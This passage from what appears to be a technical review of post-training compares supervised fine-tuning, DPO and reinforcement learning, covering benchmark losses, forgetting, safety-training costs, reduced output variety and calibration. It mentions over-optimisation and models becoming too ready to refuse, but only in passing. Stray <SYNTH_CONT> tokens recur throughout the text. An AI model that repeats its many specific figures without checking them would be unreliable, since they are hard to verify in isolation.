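Developers of open models now often publish scores for each training stage, which makes the comparison with SFT much easier. OLMo 3 has two main versions: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives scores after each stage, and the last number for Think comes from a much longer reinforcement learning run.

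| Test | Instruct, 7 billion parameters | Think, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 → 96.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 → 83.3 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 → 93.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 → 86.4 |
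| PopQA, short factual questions | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 → 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat judged by a model | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 → 83.6 |

Ettinger and colleagues report that the final Instruct model beat its SFT version on 18 of 20 tests, all except PopQA and safety. A 32-billion-parameter Instruct model beat its SFT version on 19, falling only on safety, from 92.1 to 89.5. These results suggest that training after SFT now improves scores on far more standard tests than it worsens.

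The remaining losses are probably real. PopQA scores varied by only about 0.2 points between repeated runs, so the Instruct model's 6.6-point fall during reinforcement learning wasn't noise. DPO raised the PopQA score in both models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score rose from 23.7 to 28.5 and then fell to 25.0, so comparing only the first and last scores would hide the drop.

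The Think model shows a similar trade-off in chat. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 9.5 points with DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning, returning to exactly its SFT level after about 2,300 steps. But over the extra 1,550 steps, its score on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

Narrower training made the conflict worse. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone, the IFEval score rose while the AlpacaEval score fell. They call this over-optimisation, but it is closer to an alignment tax because the run didn't target the ability that declined. Mixing in mathematics, code and general chat largely prevented the fall.

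These results need some care as evidence about RLHF:

- Few human preferences were involved. In the Think model's DPO data, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning stage mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, with a language model judging general chat.
- The developers used many of the same tests to choose training data and checkpoints. Abilities outside those tests may have suffered more.
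- The Instruct model's SFT score is an unusual baseline. As *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains, its SFT began from the 7-billion-parameter Think model's SFT version, using data with the reasoning removed.

The last point matters most for mathematics. The Think model of that size scored 94.4 on MATH after SFT, when it could reason at length, and 65.1 after further SFT taught it to answer directly. Some of the later rise to 87.3 may have come from recovering a skill that the second round of SFT had made harder to use. A model that went straight from pretraining to ordinary SFT might have gained a different amount.

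### A controlled test of the tax under DPO

Yuan (2026) measured this more directly in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*. Yuan used DPO to train an SFT version of Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs of answers about company filings. About two-thirds of the pairs contrasted a detailed answer of roughly 200 words with a shorter, vaguer one. In the rest, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. The loss also included an SFT term to keep the preferred answers probable. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and compared the resulting models with the SFT model on three tasks of 160 questions each.

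| Task | What the model had to write | Change in accuracy from SFT, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three facts from a filing, in a fixed format | −0.55 |
| Tool call | The name of a tool and its inputs | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five category labels | −30 |

Before running the main experiment, Yuan decided to count a task as preserved only if the results ruled out a change of 5 points or more. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen because an experiment is too small to detect one. Extraction met the standard, but the tool-call task did not because its result was too uncertain to rule out a loss larger than 5 points, even though the training pairs included examples of that task.

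Routing suffered most, perhaps because it needs a single short label and most of the preferred answers were long. But familiar content could also explain the order of the three tasks. The extraction questions shared many companies and sections of filings with the training pairs, while the routing task had no such overlap. Three tasks are too few to separate these two effects.

The scoring method made a large difference to measured extraction accuracy. Partway through training, accuracy appeared to have collapsed to 61.6% under exact matching, but many of the answers were correct and merely said "1" where the reference said "Item 1". When Yuan accepted such variants, accuracy was 98.8%. Format explained only part of the routing loss, because valid but wrong labels kept increasing even after invalid labels became less common.

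More than 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the model making the rejected ones less probable. Yuan had no comparison run without the SFT term, so whether this caused the damage is unclear. The experiment used one small model, artificial preferences and a method that changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters. It shows that a tax can be close to zero on one task and severe on a similar one, but not how common severe losses are.

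*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proposes defining the alignment tax as the ability a model loses when training brings it to a fixed level of safety, which would make such measurements easier to compare. Without a fixed target, a method can seem to have a low tax only because it changed the model very little. The paper's pilot instead measured the computation needed to reach a target in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took nearly the same computation at every size, while the computation needed to correct undesirable stated attitudes grew roughly with the square root of model size. This measure is closer to what Leike called a development tax than to a loss of performance.

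### The case for SFT alone

If RLHF adds cost and can damage other abilities, a developer might prefer to improve its demonstrations instead. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, makes the best-known argument for this. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-answer pairs, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what style to use when answering users.

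The InstructGPT experiments support part of this argument. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tests into instructions. Labellers preferred these models to the ordinary SFT model only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, although the SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 prompts. Evidently, a small set of demonstrations that resemble real requests can train a model much better than a far larger set of less realistic ones.

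But the LIMA comparison doesn't show that preference training is unnecessary. It compared one company's SFT model with other companies' finished products, which had different pretraining, so it couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Judges also preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's 57% of the time. A direct test would apply RLHF to LIMA and compare the two versions. InstructGPT came closer to this test, and its labellers clearly preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model, although its SFT demonstrations were probably less carefully selected than LIMA's.

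OLMo 3 gives a more recent reason to doubt that SFT is enough. After the Think model's SFT stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained it further on answers from Qwen 3 32B, and its performance got worse. When they instead used DPO, with answers from the same Qwen model as the preferred half of each pair and much weaker answers as the rejected half, performance improved on many tests. The model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers after imitating the good ones had stopped helping. Reinforcement learning also generally worked better after DPO than directly after SFT.

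It is also hard to find a modern SFT model that hasn't benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning. The Think model's SFT examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had both been trained with reinforcement learning. Copying such answers can give a new model many of the benefits at a much lower cost, and may well be the best choice for a small developer, but someone still has to train the models that write the answers.

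## Does reinforcement learning forget more than supervised fine-tuning?

When researchers train copies of one model on the same new task, reinforcement learning usually preserves more of the model's other abilities than SFT does. Most of these experiments base the reward on whether an answer is correct, so they test reinforcement learning in general more than RLHF. In InstructGPT, where the reward came from a model of human preferences, PPO lowered several reading and translation scores further than SFT had. The reasons for that difference are only partly known.

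### One model trained both ways

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no KL penalty. For SFT they used the same prompts, with worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer.

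How much a model forgets depends on how hard it is trained, so comparing one run of each method could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six older tests, including general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. As models improved on the new task, their older scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. When the new task was mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in the older scores. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't help.

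Some of these losses could have come from changes in how the models formatted their answers. To check, the researchers compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means no change, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the format of the answers, although a change in representations doesn't necessarily mean the model lost an ability.

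Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in two model families. Their SFT models learned from correct answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had generated. In the table, "loss" is the average drop in scores on tests of other abilities, including mathematics and safety, so a negative loss is an improvement. All figures are percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
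|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

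SFT taught instruction-following better than GRPO did, but it caused more forgetting. In tests of SFT on the models' own answers, a lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. In one extreme case, SFT on arithmetic puzzles cut the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. The model had probably stopped writing ordinary replies, though it may have kept much of the underlying knowledge.

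SFT does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model trained with SFT on demonstrations from a larger Qwen model did better on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, than the models trained with reinforcement learning. The same demonstrations caused much broader forgetting in Gemma, a model from a different family.

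### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model moves, whichever method moves it. They measure the distance as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

where τ is the new task, π₀ the starting model and π the trained one. The order of the two models is the reverse of the one in the RLHF penalty, so this measure is especially large when the trained model has almost stopped giving answers it used to give. A developer can calculate it from the new task's prompts alone, without testing any older ability.

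To study this with little compute, the researchers built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. A small network had to label each image with a digit, and any label that was correctly even or odd counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all acceptable for a picture of a 4. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing together, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the reinforcement learning version could use any correct labels.

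Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network starts by giving each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. It will always be right if it moves to 0.20 for each even label, or if it always answers 0. Its KL from the starting network, in the order used for the RLHF penalty, is 0.11 nats in the first case and 1.71 nats in the second.

Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, and it followed the same curve for SFT and reinforcement learning. A quadratic fitted this curve with an R² of 0.96. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence gave nearly as good a fit (0.93), but measures of how much the network's parameters had changed gave R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58.

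The researchers then calculated the correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions and used them for SFT. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns to give than on the training algorithm.

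The evidence is weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues' own experiments gave an R² of 0.71. Chen and colleagues measured the same distance in their two smallest models and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, or an R² of about 0.27. One reason is that distances on different tasks aren't comparable. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model moved 70.6 nats when GRPO taught it arithmetic puzzles and lost nothing elsewhere, but moved 61.1 nats during SFT on instructions and lost 26.2 points. Even on a single task, a larger distance didn't always mean more forgetting. After training on general knowledge, an SFT version that had moved 39.3 nats had lost more than one that had moved 48.4.

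Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, also question the law. Using the same Qwen model and chemistry questions, they found that reinforcement learning retained more than SFT despite a larger KL from the starting model. But they measured KL on the older tasks, and the law is about KL on the new task, so their result doesn't directly contradict it. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign when comparing runs on one task, but it is too unreliable to replace tests of the abilities a developer wants to keep.

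### Why learning from one's own answers helps

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, which means the model trains on answers it has just written. With a right-or-wrong reward, each update makes the correct answers more probable. The updates do not directly reinforce kinds of answer that the model never gives.

This leads towards the nearest solution. Let S be the set of correct answers and π₀(S) the starting model's chance of giving one. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

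$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

The last term is fixed. The other term is zero only if q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, as happens when the model stops giving wrong answers but otherwise stays the same. A model that is initially right 20% of the time can therefore reach 100% accuracy with a KL of 1.6 nats. SFT on solutions in an unfamiliar style may lead to a much larger KL for the same accuracy.

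Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to this nearest solution under conditions that neural networks only roughly meet. In the toy task, reinforcement learning forgot more than the oracle SFT did, so it evidently didn't fully converge.

Chen and colleagues use one bell curve to represent a model's existing abilities and another to represent the new task. SFT on the new task moved probability away from the old curve to cover the new one. Reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact, unless the new task was very far from anything the model already did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result for a similar setup. If the training data contain only the new task, the SFT loss is lowest when the old behaviour has disappeared completely. But the reinforcement learning objective in that proof has a mixture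 that includes the old behaviour as its target. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the comparison therefore depends on the choice of target as well as the training objective.

### The rival explanation

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven image-question tasks in turn. By the end, scores had fallen from their peaks by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, SFT lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The learning rate for SFT was ten times that for GRPO, which may account for some of the difference.

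Their explanation is that GRPO updates selectively. A prompt causes no update if all its sampled answers earn the same reward, as happens when the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues' view as being that negative examples matter, because reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less probable, whereas SFT doesn't train on wrong answers.

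Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of negative examples on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Learns from correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

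The amount of forgetting depended on the source of the answers, not on whether training used negative examples. This is fairly strong evidence against the negative-example explanation, but it comes from one task, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, also differs from GRPO in other ways.

These results also count against the selective-update explanation. 1–0 Reinforce keeps training on questions the model always gets right, yet it causes little forgetting. And skipping questions that are too hard isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers written by the starting model, which left out every question it had failed in all five attempts. After training on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO.

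The on-policy explanation can still account for that last result. Although the model had written the answers itself, it wrote them all before training began, and they became less typical of it as it changed. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers before each pass through the data, SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

The KL penalty isn't the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less, either. Shenfeld and colleagues used none, and removing it made little difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Lai and colleagues also saw little change on their seven tasks when they removed it, but training became so unstable that they had to restart it several times. Accuracy also fell from 86.6% to 74.2% on one test of whether the model invents objects in images.

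### Making expert solutions more familiar

A model can't learn from its own correct answers if it never produces any. To address this, *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) rewrites expert solutions to resemble what the model would have written. The model first reads an expert's solution and writes its own version. The procedure then repeatedly picks a random point in the current version and has the model rewrite everything after it. It tends to keep rewrites that the model would be more likely to produce without seeing the expert's solution. The model then trains on the final version by ordinary SFT.

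The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by average accuracy on older tests.

| Task and Qwen 2.5 model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SFT on resampled solutions | On-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 7B | 34.3%, 59.7% | 61.8%, 52.0% | 66.0%, 58.6% | 61.8%, 56.8% |
| Mathematics, 3B | 31.5%, 42.2% | 24.3%, 38.9% | 49.5%, 42.0% | 45.7%, 41.4% |
| Medicine, 7B | 35.3%, 59.7% | 44.8%, 35.3% | 45.8%, 51.6% | 46.6%, 50.1% |

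The on-policy method was GRPO for mathematics and self-distillation for the other tasks. In self-distillation, the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that was given the expert's solution.

This supports the idea that SFT forgets because of its data. The solutions also have to suit the particular model. A Qwen model trained on solutions resampled for Olmo, another open model, did worse than it did with any of the other methods. But familiar data don't eliminate forgetting. In medicine, the older scores still fell by 8.1 points on average, and the general knowledge score fell further with resampled solutions (from 68.7% to 52.3%) than with ordinary SFT (to 61.4%).

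### Supervised safety training can also carry a tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Tax* that alignment training can weaken a model's abilities without any reinforcement learning. They used SFT to teach three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length before answering to refuse harmful requests. One set of 1,000 examples, DirectRefusal, paired each request with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal. The other set, taken from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning. The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA's science questions and the percentage of harmful requests it answered harmfully.

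| Model | GPQA: before, DirectRefusal, SafeChain | Harmful answers: before, DirectRefusal, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6, 35.4, 51.5 | 60.4, 0.8, 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6, 40.4, 54.5 | 50.7, 6.3, 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5, 34.8, 41.4 | 29.5, 1.2, 30.5 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers from s1.1-32B but sharply reduced its reasoning scores. The model solved 4 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, down from 12. Its average over three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by its parent model, which had not been trained to reason at length. Five passes through examples with almost no reasoning may have taught the model to stop thinking early, as well as to refuse.

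The DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain. The dataset's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that familiar data do less damage. This fits the on-policy explanation, but the DeepSeek model also became only slightly safer, so it may have changed less. LIMO-32B lost eight points after training on SafeChain and became no safer. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning would have reduced performance less for the same improvement in safety.

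### Why did PPO lose more than SFT in InstructGPT?

PPO's extra losses in InstructGPT don't directly contradict the newer experiments, because most of those experiments started both methods from the same model, whereas InstructGPT applied PPO after a round of SFT. Several other differences could also matter, and experiments have tested some better than others.

**The starting model.** Most of the other experiments began with chat models, which had already been trained to answer users, while OpenAI began with GPT-3. Researchers have partly tested whether this difference explains the results, and the evidence doesn't favour it. Karan and colleagues' mathematics experiment began with a pretrained model that had no chat training, and GRPO still lost less than SFT. Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after SFT, as OpenAI did, but their final model shared about 68% of the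 attention heads (network components) that the original used for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model.

Longer reinforcement learning can cause forgetting. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model using only rewards for reasoning. After about 100 iterations, it fell behind the starting model on general abilities, and its perception score dropped by 7%. Averages may hide such losses. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with GRPO kept losing the ability to solve particular problems while overall accuracy stayed level. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SFT changed a model's parameters far more than reinforcement learning did, and noted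 that the pattern of forgetting might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. PPO may have changed InstructGPT more than SFT did, but that is conjecture.

A learned reward could plausibly cause more forgetting than a right-or-wrong reward, but this is untested because none of these experiments trained the same model with both kinds of reward and kept everything else the same. With a right-or-wrong reward, training has nothing left to improve once every answer is right, and the nearest policy that achieves this may be only a nat or two of KL divergence from the starting model. A preference model can almost always give some other answer a higher score, so training can keep changing the policy. It may also reward full, conversational answers, which changes how the policy writes everywhere. Still, the kind of reward can't explain all the results. Phan and colleagues' model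 forgot with checkable rewards, and OLMo 3 lost some factual recall during a stage that mostly used them, while Anthropic's larger models lost little after training against a learned reward.

InstructGPT's scores support the explanation that results differ because studies tested different abilities, since PPO's largest losses were on tests that required a written answer. Three of Shenfeld and colleagues' six tests were multiple-choice, including HellaSwag, and neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested translation or short answers about a passage. The kind of recall also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which factual scores fell as RLHF optimised the reward more strongly, but reports that reasoning models recalled structured knowledge better than their base models did.

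The most likely explanation combines the last two: a learned reward changed how InstructGPT wrote, and the tests with the largest losses were those most sensitive to that change. Running InstructGPT's reading and translation tests on the newer pairs of models would show whether reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also preserves those abilities. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train two copies of the same SFT model, one against a preference model and the other against checkable answers, using the same prompts and stopping both at the same KL.

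## Does RLHF cost variety, calibration or willingness to answer?

RLHF often makes a model's answers to a prompt more alike, and it can leave the model overconfident or too ready to refuse. SFT can cause these problems too, and in one recent family of models it caused most of the loss of variety. Ordinary preference tests miss much of the harm, because someone who sees one good answer can't tell whether the next ten would be nearly the same.

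### Better answers to new prompts, but less varied ones

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO in 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and took instruction-following models from AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers, both on familiar kinds of prompt and on less familiar ones, such as news articles and instructions with several linked steps.

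RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and its advantage was largest on multi-step instructions. In summarisation, every method's performance fell by about the same amount from Reddit to news, so RLHF was better overall but generalised no better. The news result depends on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summaries 8% of the time, but human labellers preferred each to the reference 30% of the time.

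To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. If D is any score for how varied a set of texts is, and y with subscripts i and j is the j-th answer to prompt i, their two measures are

$$D_{\text{per-input}} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,16}), \qquad D_{\text{across-input}} = D(y_{1,1},\, y_{2,1},\dots,y_{500,1})$$

Per-prompt diversity is how much the answers to one prompt differ. Across-prompt diversity compares single answers to different prompts, and can reveal a model that writes in the same way whatever the question. The study measured diversity by the number of distinct word sequences, the average difference in meaning (calculated from a language model's numerical representations of the answers), and how often the answers contradicted each other.

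RLHF summaries of the same post varied much less than SFT summaries in wording and meaning, though not in how often they contradicted each other. The difference was much smaller across posts. Best-of-16 summaries varied across posts about as much as SFT summaries, or more, which suggests that the reward model alone didn't cause RLHF's drop in variety across posts.

This evidence covers only summaries. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit short texts and RLHF answers tend to be longer.

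### Why raising the reward narrows the answers

The policy that best meets the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's SFT probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose a user asks for a metaphor about time and the SFT model could give four answers. The probabilities and rewards here are illustrative.

| Metaphor | SFT probability | Reward | Probability after RLHF, β = 0.1 | Probability after RLHF, β = 0.05 |
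|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Thief | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Weaver | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Candle | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Effective number of metaphors | 3.6 | | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The effective number is e raised to the entropy of the distribution. It is 4 when four metaphors are equally likely and 1 when the model always gives the same one. The rewards in the table are so close that a labeller would choose the river over the candle only 55% of the time, yet the model almost stops using the candle.

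The arithmetic that can amplify a slight preference for agreeable answers can also turn a small majority opinion into a near-unanimous one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which combines a term that favours answers likely under the SFT model with a term that favours variety. The paper proposes weighting the two terms separately, so that a developer can encourage more variety without weakening the first term.

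When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty (β) on the summarisation task, the summaries became less varied and generally worse, although by this formula a stronger penalty should preserve variety. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which PPO may not reach, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Labellers' tastes may add to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that annotators systematically favour familiar text. One way to model this is to add α times the logarithm of an answer's SFT probability to its reward. The trained policy then raises each SFT probability to the power 1 + α/β before rescaling. If α equals β and the four metaphors are otherwise equally good, the river's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.53 and the candle's falls from 0.10 to 0.03. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points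 out that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep this bias, because the preferences themselves are biased.

### How alike are recent models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

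Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt will always look similar because they share a topic and a format. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But neither group collected human answers for comparison, so it is hard to say whether the models are less varied than people.

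In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, models still strongly favour one metaphor. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 recent models used a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. All 15 are finished models, so these figures can't be used to identify which stage of training produced the preference.

### Which stage of training removes the variety?

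*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured the variety of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models' outputs on 15 tasks as training progressed. In the Think version, SFT removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety in meaning, DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. The Instruct version had lost 38 points by the end of SFT, then lost another 23 in DPO and 5 in reinforcement learning. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

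The difference probably comes from the data. Two related models wrote all the Think version's SFT answers, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. When SFT has already made the answers alike, DPO has little variety left to remove. Models trained without SFT or DPO kept 93% of the variety but were much less accurate. The reinforcement learning stage based its rewards on checkable answers, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of a learned reward model.

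Other experiments found that variety was lost at a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared four preference methods starting from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model: PPO, DPO, KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with a comparison of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the average difference in meaning among 16 answers to a prompt.

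| Method | Familiar instructions | AlpacaEval | Multi-step instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.211 | 0.370 |
| PPO | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.209 | 0.340 |
| DPO | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.362 |
| KTO | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.346 |
| ORPO | 0.260 | 0.308 | 0.212 | 0.375 |

In Janiak and colleagues' tests, DPO and KTO scored below SFT for variety on all four test sets, but PPO scored above SFT on two. Their conclusion that every method except ORPO reduces variety is therefore too strong for PPO. PPO's clearest loss of variety was on summaries, where Kirk and colleagues had also found a loss. Janiak and colleagues kept their PPO policy within 6 nats of the SFT model, which may have limited the loss.

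### Is less variety a loss?

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. In the OLMo 3 experiment, the researchers also measured variety among correct answers only. On one Python test, less than a tenth of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it had come from eliminating wrong programs. About 60% remained on mathematics, and 83% on following precise instructions.

The conflict is clearest in stories. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 in the pretrained model to about 2.6 in the finished models, yet a language-model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The finished models are better for someone who wants one story, but may not be better for someone who wants twenty plots to choose from, or for a magazine whose contributors all use the same assistant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*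 cites experiments in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar, and in which essays written with InstructGPT had less varied content.

Users can recover some variety by asking for it. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for all the answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues also increased variety through prompting alone.

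### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort n answers into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its error is 0.075.

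OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" gives the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of the general-knowledge test MMLU, calibration error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. The model's accuracy on exam questions barely changed, but its confidence became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

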